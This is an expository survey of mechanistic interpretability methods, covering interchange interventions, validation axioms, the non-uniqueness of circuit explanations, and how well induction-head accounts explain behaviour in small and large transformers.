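Correct sums alone can't show that a network computes $a + b$ and then adds $c$. It might instead compute $b + c$ and then add $a$, and since $(a+b)+c = a+(b+c)$, both procedures give the same answer on every input. Replacing the value at location $Z$ with its value from a source input can tell them apart, but only if the researcher chooses the source well. Suppose the original input is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The network then returns 12 whether $Z$ holds $a + b$ (9 + 3) or $b + c$ (1 + 11). With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the first hypothesis predicts 12 and the second predicts 15, but a location that holds only $c$ would also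 give 12.

| What $Z$ holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $c$ alone | 9 | 12 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 18 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore run many swaps and report how often the network and the model agree. For a set $D$ of pairs, each with a base $x$ and a source $x'$, the *interchange intervention accuracy* is

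$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{Z\leftarrow Z(x')}(x) = H_{S\leftarrow S(x')}(x)\right],$$

where $N$ is the network, $H$ is the hypothesised model, the arrows stand for the swaps, and the bracket counts 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. If the base and source are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap, and the measure reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs.

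The same experiment also gives the indirect effect of $Z$, which is the output after the swap minus the normal output. Calculating it requires no hypothesis about what $Z$ holds. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), changing the whole input raises the output from 6 to 18, a total effect of 12. If $Z$ holds $a + b$, swapping $Z$ alone raises the output from 6 to 12, an indirect effect of 6, so half of the input's influence passes through $Z$. But the indirect effect is also 6 if $Z$ holds only $c$. It therefore measures how much influence passes through a location but can't replace interchange intervention accuracy, which tests a claim about what the location holds.

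### Finding a variable in a trained network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task they call hierarchical equality. The network receives four objects and must answer "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious procedure is to compare the first pair, compare the second pair, and then compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to follow this procedure. With three possible shapes for each object, there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two sources. They report that the network and the procedure respond the same way to all of these swaps, and they provide code to check this.

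When a network learns the task from examples, researchers can't tell from its weights what procedure it uses, and it may spread a variable such as "the first pair matches" over many neurons. In 2024, Geiger and other colleagues published a paper that addressed this with *distributed alignment search*. The method uses a matrix $R$ to rotate a layer's activation vector into new coordinates. It replaces some of those coordinates with the ones from the source run, rotates the vector back, and lets the network finish. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the model's predictions as often as possible. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs that they did not use to train $R$.

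Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They used vectors of four numbers as objects and a three-layer MLP with 16 neurons per layer, which answered more than 99% of cases correctly. They tested three procedures, all of which give the right answer on every input. One compares both pairs before combining the results, another compares only the left pair first, and the last copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. With rotations, the two procedures that begin with a comparison lost much of their accuracy in the third layer, as Geiger's group had found. The copying procedure stayed at around 50% throughout, roughly the accuracy of guessing on a true-or-false task.

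Interventions distinguished procedures that no behavioural test could have told apart. They did not identify a single correct description, because a network that compares both pairs also compares the left pair, and both descriptions can be true of it.

### A complete chain with nothing in it

A causal graph with one arrow from input to output fits any behaviour, as Geiger and colleagues note. For the adding network, the graph would link $(a, b, c)$ directly to $a + b + c$. This graph has no gap and passes every test that changes the inputs, but it doesn't explain how the network adds.

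The End-to-end definition excludes this graph, as it does any behavioural test, but adding an intermediate node easily gets around this exclusion. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 1 and 10. They tested seven hypotheses about each layer, each with a single intermediate variable $P$. In one, $P$ is the full sum $a + b + c$, and the output copies $P$.

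That hypothesis scored perfectly at every layer. Yet in the first four layers Pîslar and colleagues could locate $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately, and they concluded that the network had not yet added any of them together. The score is perfect because the part they swapped held everything about the input that affects the output, which is also why swapping the whole residual stream carries over the other prompt's answer. They call this hypothesis the *trivial model* and treat it as a black box.

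A hypothesis can therefore cover the whole path from input to output, include an intermediate variable and have perfect accuracy, yet still be wrong about what the network has computed at that intermediate point.

### A standard for the steps

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024, later published at ICML 2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues propose a standard for the intermediate steps of an explanation. They are closer to the End-to-end definition than most researchers. They say mechanistic interpretability typically refers to attempts to understand a model's behaviour completely, but acknowledge that people also use the term for analyses of particular circuits.

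Their standard divides the network $t$ into stages $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the explanation $h$ into the same number of steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after stage $i$ into the explanation's terms, and $\gamma_i$ translates back. Write $t_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ stages run in order, and $t_{>i}$ for the rest. On inputs $x$ from a chosen distribution, each of the following equations must hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at every stage:

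- *Prefix equivalence:* $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$. The explanation, run from the input, arrives at the same intermediate value as the network.
- *Component equivalence:* $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))$. A single step of the explanation, given the network's own previous value, produces the right next value.
- *Prefix replaceability:* $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$. The network's answer stays the same when the explanation replaces everything up to stage $i$.
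- *Component replaceability:* $t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))$. The answer stays the same when the explanation replaces stage $i$ alone.

Palumbo and colleagues object that interchange intervention accuracy does not check intermediate values directly, as the two equivalence axioms do. They object similarly to causal scrubbing, a related method that replaces activations with ones the hypothesis treats as interchangeable.

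Their main case study is a two-layer transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", and up to five variables. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to their explanation, the first block groups the tokens into clauses, 34 neurons in the second block evaluate the formula under various assignments, and the output layer answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

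The paper describes the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one assignment on a list. The more complicated description uses decision trees, which allow for assignments that make the neuron less active. The table gives upper confidence limits on the error rates.

| Error | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation gives the wrong neuron states | 30.9% | 18.2% |
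| Network's answer changes when the explanation replaces everything up to the neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

A researcher who looked only at outputs would prefer the simple lists, even though they misdescribe the neurons far more often.

The axioms also help to clarify the disagreement over how much of the path an explanation must cover. A researcher can test component equivalence and component replaceability for one stage without explaining any other, so a partial explanation can pass both. The prefix axioms require an explanation of everything from the input up to the stage in question. The component axioms imply them only in a weak form, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten stages is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as 50%, and a chain of twenty could be wrong on every input. This is a good reason to test a claim about a whole pathway from end to end.

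Analysts still have a lot of freedom under this standard, including in what they count as the same value. The clauses that Palumbo and colleagues read from the first block matched the true ones on every test formula, but only when "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" counted as equal. Otherwise, the error rate rose to 85%. This choice also mattered when they tested a known explanation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect later on, but failed completely when they compared one step's values rounded to one decimal place.

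The analyst also chooses the number of stages, because Palumbo and colleagues' axioms test the claimed steps but don't set how many steps there must be. If the analyst treats the whole network as a single stage, the explanation "it returns the sum" passes all four axioms. Palumbo and colleagues require the explanation to be in a language people can interpret, but they regard interpretability as subjective and don't try to formalise it.

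### Explanations that hold for some inputs

Most hypotheses about trained networks are right on some swaps and wrong on others. In the adding network of Pîslar and colleagues, only the trivial model scored perfectly between layers 4 and 11. Of the three hypotheses that add two numbers first, $a + b$ did best. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because the network has access to $a$ but not $c$ when it processes $b$. They ask what a researcher should conclude if 70% of swaps succeed, since the hypothesis could be mostly right or completely misleading.

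They respond by letting different hypotheses cover different inputs. The adding task has 1,000 possible inputs. For each hypothesis and each pair of inputs, they recorded whether the swap succeeded in both directions, one, or neither. An algorithm then gives each hypothesis as many inputs as it can while keeping the average success rate above a chosen threshold, and it assigns the remaining inputs to the trivial model. The *strength* of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

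At layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single hypotheses when the threshold was 90% or higher, but not at 80%. The advantage was clearer on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues allowed no failed swaps, single hypotheses at layer 10 covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

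For the other 12% of inputs, the best combination still runs from input to output, but it explains no more than the trivial model does. An explanation can thus be complete for some inputs and absent for others. The algorithm also sorts inputs by whether their swaps succeed, rather than by a rule such as "$a$ is at most 3". Until someone finds such a rule, the combined hypothesis can't be used to predict which procedure the network will use on an untested input.

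### Mappings that can fit any procedure

All of these tests depend on a mapping between the network and the explanation, and they can become uninformative if the mapping is too flexible. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be any invertible function, however complicated, then *any* procedure that solves a task is a perfect causal abstraction of *any* network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Each layer must keep enough information to distinguish all the inputs, and must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also be large enough to lay out the procedure's variables in order.

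Roughly, the result holds because if a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute the input from them, and then the value that any variable in any procedure should have. After a swap, the map can set the activations so that the network gives whatever answer the procedure predicts.

Their experiments suggest that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. When they replaced the rotations in the hierarchical equality experiment with non-linear maps, the drop in the third layer disappeared, and even a network with random weights reached more than 80% accuracy. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. Non-linear maps achieved 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

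The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues have the same weakness if the translations are unrestricted. When the activations identify the input, $\alpha_i$ can compute whatever value the explanation gives for that input, so both equivalence axioms hold automatically. $\gamma_i$ can satisfy the replaceability axioms by returning any activations that lead to the right answer.

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, as many researchers already do because they think networks encode features as directions in activation space. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the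 intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned part of it themselves. For example, if a layer holds $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate directions, a linear map can read off $a + b + c$ even though the network hasn't added them.

Geiger and colleagues don't want to require linearity because they worry that it would exclude real structure. They prefer to treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. Sutter and colleagues' theorem makes this harder, because the usual experiment can't refute any hypothesis if the maps are unrestricted.

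Testing on unfamiliar inputs is a more promising safeguard. Sutter and colleagues say their theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but with extreme overfitting, and it doesn't show that the map will work on new data. Their learned maps did work on new sentences, but failed when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that captured a real variable for word order should not depend on the names. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to believe the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

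### Many explanations for one network

Simple mappings don't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to check every circuit in it. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

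They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they deleted everything outside a circuit and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in total. Second, they took two procedures for computing XOR and looked for each in the network. Both matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and they found 159 ways of mapping the two procedures onto it.

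These results bear on the end-to-end definition because Méloux and colleagues define a circuit as including at least one path from input to output. Their explanations span the whole path and pass the field's usual tests, yet most of them contradict each other about what the network computes or where. Some of the disagreements are probably minor, since two circuits count as different even if one only adds a neuron that the other works without. The finding that two different procedures both fit perfectly is harder to dismiss. Partial explanations can have the same problem within the part of the path they cover, so the result doesn't favour either side of the dispute over span, but it does give reason to doubt that a complete path would settle what the network is doing.

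The problem grew with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations in the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. All these networks are tiny and very different from language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at larger scales, but think anyone who believes this should show why.

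Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. A pragmatist could say that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it gives up the claim to have found *the* mechanism, which is much of the reason to demand a complete causal chain. Someone who wants uniqueness could prefer the smallest circuit, but in these experiments size did not narrow the candidates to one, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a circuit that follows a completely different procedure. They see more promise in stricter forms of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify leaving anything out. They also suggest testing each explanation against several independent criteria.

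Perhaps no criterion will be enough. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

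## Induction heads: which links are explained and which are missing

Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate what the end-to-end definition requires with a language model that reads "ABABA", where A and B stand for any two tokens, and predicts "B". Induction heads help produce this prediction, but Saphra and Wiegreffe think these heads leave two links unexplained: how the model identifies the input as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B". Researchers have traced most of both links in very small models without MLPs, but much less of either in large language models.

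### How two heads complete the pattern

The standard mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. At every position, a *previous-token head* in the first layer attends to the position just before and copies information about that token into the current position's residual stream, which then contains information about both tokens.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match for A? |
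|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | "A came before" | yes |
| 3 | A | "B came before" | no |
| 4 | B | "A came before" | yes |
| 5 | A | "B came before" | no |

The model makes its prediction at position 5, where the current token is A. The induction head, in the second layer, forms a query from that token and compares it with keys that encode the token before each position. The query matches positions 2 and 4. Suppose each match scores 5 and every other position scores 0. The softmax then gives each matching position a weight of $e^5/(2e^5+3) \approx 0.495$, which leaves about 1% for the other three. The head collects its values from positions 2 and 4, which both hold B, and its output raises the logit of B.

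The mechanism depends on each key describing the token before its own position. If each key instead described the token at its own position, the query would match the A's at positions 1, 3 and 5, and the head would promote A.

The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues checked this by giving a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow which would not help. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens. When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, these heads attend to a special token at the start and do almost nothing.

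### The matrices behind the two heads

Elhage and colleagues derived this account from the weights of *attention-only* transformers, which have no MLPs. They first separated the two jobs of an attention head. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

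After the softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$, the head adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V,$$

to the stream at position $i$. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes as a result.

Now let $W_E$ be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ the one that turns the final vectors into logits. A one-layer attention-only model is then

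$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right).$$

The factor to the left of each $\otimes$ describes how information moves between positions, and the factor to the right describes what happens to each vector. The first term is the direct path from a token to the logits. It moves nothing between positions, so it can only use the current token, for example to predict "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is a path from tokens through one head to the logits.

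This account covers the whole path from input to output, and it predicts specific mistakes. Suppose one head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and promotes "mind" and "bay" as the next word. This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what the head promotes depends only on the word it attends to, so it also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of real one-layer models.

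Adding a second layer gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2} A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right) + \sum_{h_1 \in H_1,\, h_2 \in H_2} \left(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\right) \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\right),$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the heads in each layer. With eight heads per layer, this makes 1 + 16 + 64 = 81 terms. The 64 are pairs in which a second-layer head moves what a first-layer head has already moved. When Elhage and colleagues ablated all such pairs in their two-layer model, the loss changed little. Most of the work came from second-layer heads acting on their own.

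The expansion takes the attention patterns as given, though, and induction depends on how the second-layer pattern arises. Elhage and colleagues therefore expanded the attention scores in the same way. The query can come straight from the current token or through a first-layer head, and so can the key. In the term that creates an induction head, the query comes straight from the current token and the key comes through the previous-token head. If that head attends entirely to the previous position, the term is

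$$t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E\right) t_{j-1},$$

where $t_i$ is the current token and $t_{j-1}$ is the token just before position $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement, in which one head's output shapes another head's keys, *K-composition*.

The theory predicts that the matrix in the brackets should give high scores when its two tokens are the same, and that the induction head's own path to the logits, $W_U W_{OV}^{\text{ind}} W_E$, should raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has some 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when a matrix maps tokens to themselves. All the induction heads in their model scored near the positive extreme on both matrices. They admit that this evidence is imperfect,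 because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

A later correction to "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reported a bug in the code that had measured how strongly the heads compose. The corrected figures still showed K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This small model therefore used a more complicated mechanism than the minimal two-head version of induction.

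Elhage and colleagues wanted to give "an end-to-end mechanistic account" of these models, and they contrast this with earlier work that described attention patterns. The difference matters for induction because an induction head's attention pattern shows which earlier token it copies, but not how it found that token. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would not know what the previous-token head was for.

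### Evidence from small and large models

Reading weights in this way becomes much harder once a model has MLPs, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) changed the definition to a behavioral one, which leaves the mechanism open. A head counts as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (*prefix matching*) and raises that token's logit (*copying*).

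"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" investigates whether induction heads are responsible for most *in-context learning*, meaning a model's improvement at predicting text as it reads more of it. The paper measures this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The study covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of heads. The paper rates its strongest evidence as follows.

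| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from removing heads. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but some of the learning in those models could come from interactions between attention layers and MLPs, so the size of the reduction doesn't show how much the heads contribute by themselves.

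A second experiment changed the architecture. One-layer models can't normally form induction heads, because nothing comes before the first layer to shift the keys. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix its key at one position with its key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the shifted key is what small models had been missing.

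Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so they relied mostly on timing. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning jumped in the same period from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability the model gives the correct token by roughly 1.5.) The two changes are unlikely to have coincided by chance in dozens of models. But Olsson and colleagues point out that models might learn at this stage to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

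Olsson and colleagues also looked at individual heads in a 40-layer model. One head that copied random sequences also tracked the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped to label pairs such as "purple frog" by their categories, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. The researchers suspected that these heads match meanings in the way that simpler heads match tokens. They could not confirm this from the weights, and wrote that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in any model with MLP layers.

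### Scrubbing the two-head account

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a test that can measure how much of an induction head's behaviour the two-head account explains. Positive eigenvalues don't show this, even in attention-only models. The test treats each hypothesis as a list of what matters in a computation, replaces everything else, and measures how well the model still performs.

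Suppose researchers hypothesize that a unit represents whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. That is true of both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so they should be able to replace the unit's activation on one input with its activation on the other without hurting the model's performance. If they also hypothesize that the third number is irrelevant to the unit, they can replace that number with one from any input. The algorithm makes all such replacements at once, working back from the output to the input.

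In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's researchers applied the method to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. They picked out two induction heads and one previous-token head by their attention patterns. For test data they used web text that ended in tokens after which induction is often helpful. The model's loss on this text was 0.160. When they gave the induction heads unrelated text, it rose to 0.213, so the heads' contribution was 0.053. Each hypothesis received a score for how much of this it preserved:

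$$\text{recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213 - 0.160}.$$

They tested the induction heads' queries, keys and values separately and then together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads at the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
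| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies those heads again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account did badly mainly because it takes the queries straight from the token embedding, while the model also used what the first-layer heads had added at that position. Allowing the last three tokens helped because the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. If "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then "urs" after "D" is a better reason to expect "ley" than "urs" alone. Three of the four heads in the fourth row attend to every earlier copy of the current token. The fourth is the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token;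 for instance, it tends to skip over an apostrophe.

The fourth hypothesis scores highest but explains less than the two below it, because it lets four heads run as they are without describing what they do. Redwood's researchers accepted a lower score in exchange for more specific claims.

In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores, so the losses compound. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 36%, and the measured combined score is 35%. Someone who tested only the values would have thought the standard account nearly right.

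The 35% score is harder to interpret. Redwood's researchers had asked some of the people behind the original induction work to guess it, and their guesses were roughly correct, so at least some of them already thought the simple account left a lot out. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Shlegeris would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but could not tell whether lower-scoring explanations were mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. Neel Nanda, in a comment on the method, worried that its standard for what counts as a circuit was too strict.

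High scores can also be misleading. According to Redwood Research, a hypothesis can score too well if it omits a part of the network that works against the behaviour, because scrubbing that part improves performance. The method can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data.

### Two verdicts on the same discovery

*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (Nanda, 2022) defines an *end-to-end circuit* as one that describes how the model's input becomes its output, "ideally with several interpretable intermediate computations". Nanda gives induction heads as one of two examples. The counterexample is a curve-detecting circuit in an image model, which isn't end-to-end because it stops at a neuron inside the network. Two years later, Saphra and Wiegreffe used induction heads as their example of work that is not end-to-end.

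The disagreement is partly about what "induction heads" means. Nanda's glossary describes an induction circuit of two heads working together, and this circuit can run from the tokens to the logits. Saphra and Wiegreffe say induction heads are one component in the causal pathway. If they mean the second-layer head alone, they are right even about the smallest models, because that head can't find B without the previous-token head.

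Alexandre Variengien's *Some common confusion about induction heads* (2023) distinguishes *mechanistic* induction heads, which use the two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in small models, from *behavioural* ones, which pass the tests that Olsson and colleagues ran on random tokens. Every mechanistic induction head is also a behavioural one, but a head can pass the tests without using that circuit. Variengien had met many people who believed that researchers had worked out the mechanism in large models. They had learned how the circuit works in small models, then heard that induction heads are important in large ones, and had not noticed that the second claim used the behavioural definition.

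For the same reason, no single verdict covers both cases. The two links need checking in each kind of model.

#### In a two-layer model

The minimal mechanism needs only an earlier A followed by a B. It has no step that identifies "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. Given "ABCDA", the induction head would also match position 2 and promote B, although only A repeats. In their first question, Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore assume a step that the model may not have. The head does need to find the tokens that came after an earlier A, and K-composition explains how it does so.

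Redwood's results give a little support to the idea that induction heads respond to repetition itself, though only over a very short stretch. A head that compares two preceding tokens would favour position 4 over position 2 in "ABABA", because position 4 follows "BA", just as the next token will. The explanation of this link is still incomplete, because it leaves out 11% of the heads' contribution even on text chosen to suit induction.

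The second link is better explained. Only a normalisation step and the matrix $W_U$ follow the second layer, so a researcher can calculate how the induction head's output changes every logit. Redwood's hypothesis about the values recovered 97% of the contribution. This explains why the logit of B goes up. But the model predicts B only if B's logit ends up higher than all the others, which also depends on the direct path and the remaining heads. The path expansion lists their contributions too, but in tables with billions of entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a large database, where the procedure isn't mysterious but nobody can hold the contents in mind.

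Nanda's verdict is fair if the behaviour to be explained is that the induction circuit raises the logit of B after "ABABA" in a two-layer attention-only model. The explanation goes from tokens to logits, and its steps have passed demanding though imperfect tests.

#### In a large language model

An induction head in layer 20 reads a residual stream that every head and MLP in the first 19 layers has written to. Barez and colleagues say that the same core principle holds in larger models, which pass information about context between layers and use it to retrieve tokens, but that the mechanism becomes more complex. It can also be a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some of GPT-2's induction heads use *pointer arithmetic*. In "ABABA", a head in an earlier layer would attend from position 5 to the A's at positions 1 and 3 and copy their *positions*. The induction head would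 then shift these forward by one and attend to positions 2 and 4. Saphra and Wiegreffe's summary, in which some heads search for an earlier A and others attend to the token after it, fits this version better than the two-head circuit of the small models. A model's behaviour on random tokens can't show which version it uses.

More recent work has narrowed the gap without closing it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated how strongly each component could influence each later one, using only the weights. The measure extends the one that Elhage and colleagues used for pairs of heads:

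$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $W$ is the matrix with which one component writes to the residual stream, $R$ is the matrix with which a later one reads from it, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The strongest connections between heads included the known induction circuits, although Wang had not told the method what to look for. In GPT-2 small, one cluster of closely connected heads contained all five induction heads, and ablating the cluster destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from context. Wang also found a two-dimensional part of the residual stream whose deletion removed 82–96% of induction in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

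These results show where much of the first link must run in fairly large models, but they don't yet explain it step by step. As Wang notes, the map shows which channels the weights allow, not which ones a model uses on a given text. Deleting two dimensions shows that induction needs them, but not whether they carry token identities, positions or something else. The cluster also contains heads with other jobs, so the 94.7% figure isn't for the induction heads alone.

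The second link has more obvious gaps, because a head in the middle of a large model is many layers away from the logits. The head that tracked translations scored only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process its output before it could affect the prediction. Variengien gives a clearer case from GPT-2 small, where two behavioural induction heads help complete a sentence with the right name. Later heads use the outputs of these two heads to determine which name to copy.

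MLPs may also be part of the route. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports an experiment on eight small open models that ablated the strongest induction head and, separately, the MLP in the same layer. Ablating the MLP harmed in-context copying about as much as ablating the head, or more. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. The MLP might help turn attention into a prediction, or ablating it might damage the model in general, and these results don't show which.

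Saphra and Wiegreffe's conclusion is therefore right about large language models, including most of the behaviours people care about in them, since few of those behaviours consist of repeating random tokens. Variengien suspects that many heads do something more complicated on ordinary text and default to induction when the tokens are random and contain no other usable information.

Most of the disagreement disappears once both sides name the same model and the same target behaviour. The remaining disagreement is about how much an account may leave out and still count as complete. Nanda's definition sets no limit, and researchers would disagree about whether explaining 89% of one circuit's contribution is enough.

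### How much in-context learning the heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that a mechanism understood in small models, or something close to it, produces most in-context learning in large ones. Researchers have since tested this proposal directly, so it is a useful example of what one can and can't infer from a correct account of one component.

The early results seemed to support the proposal. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They used *few-shot* prompts, which give a model several worked examples and then a new case. In one task, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, it labelled word pairs by their categories, such as a fruit and an animal.

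They ablated the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, which is about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. In a separate test, they left those heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would require, which goes from each token to the tokens that followed similar ones earlier. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Full model | Induction heads ablated | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads ablated |
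|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Recursion | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

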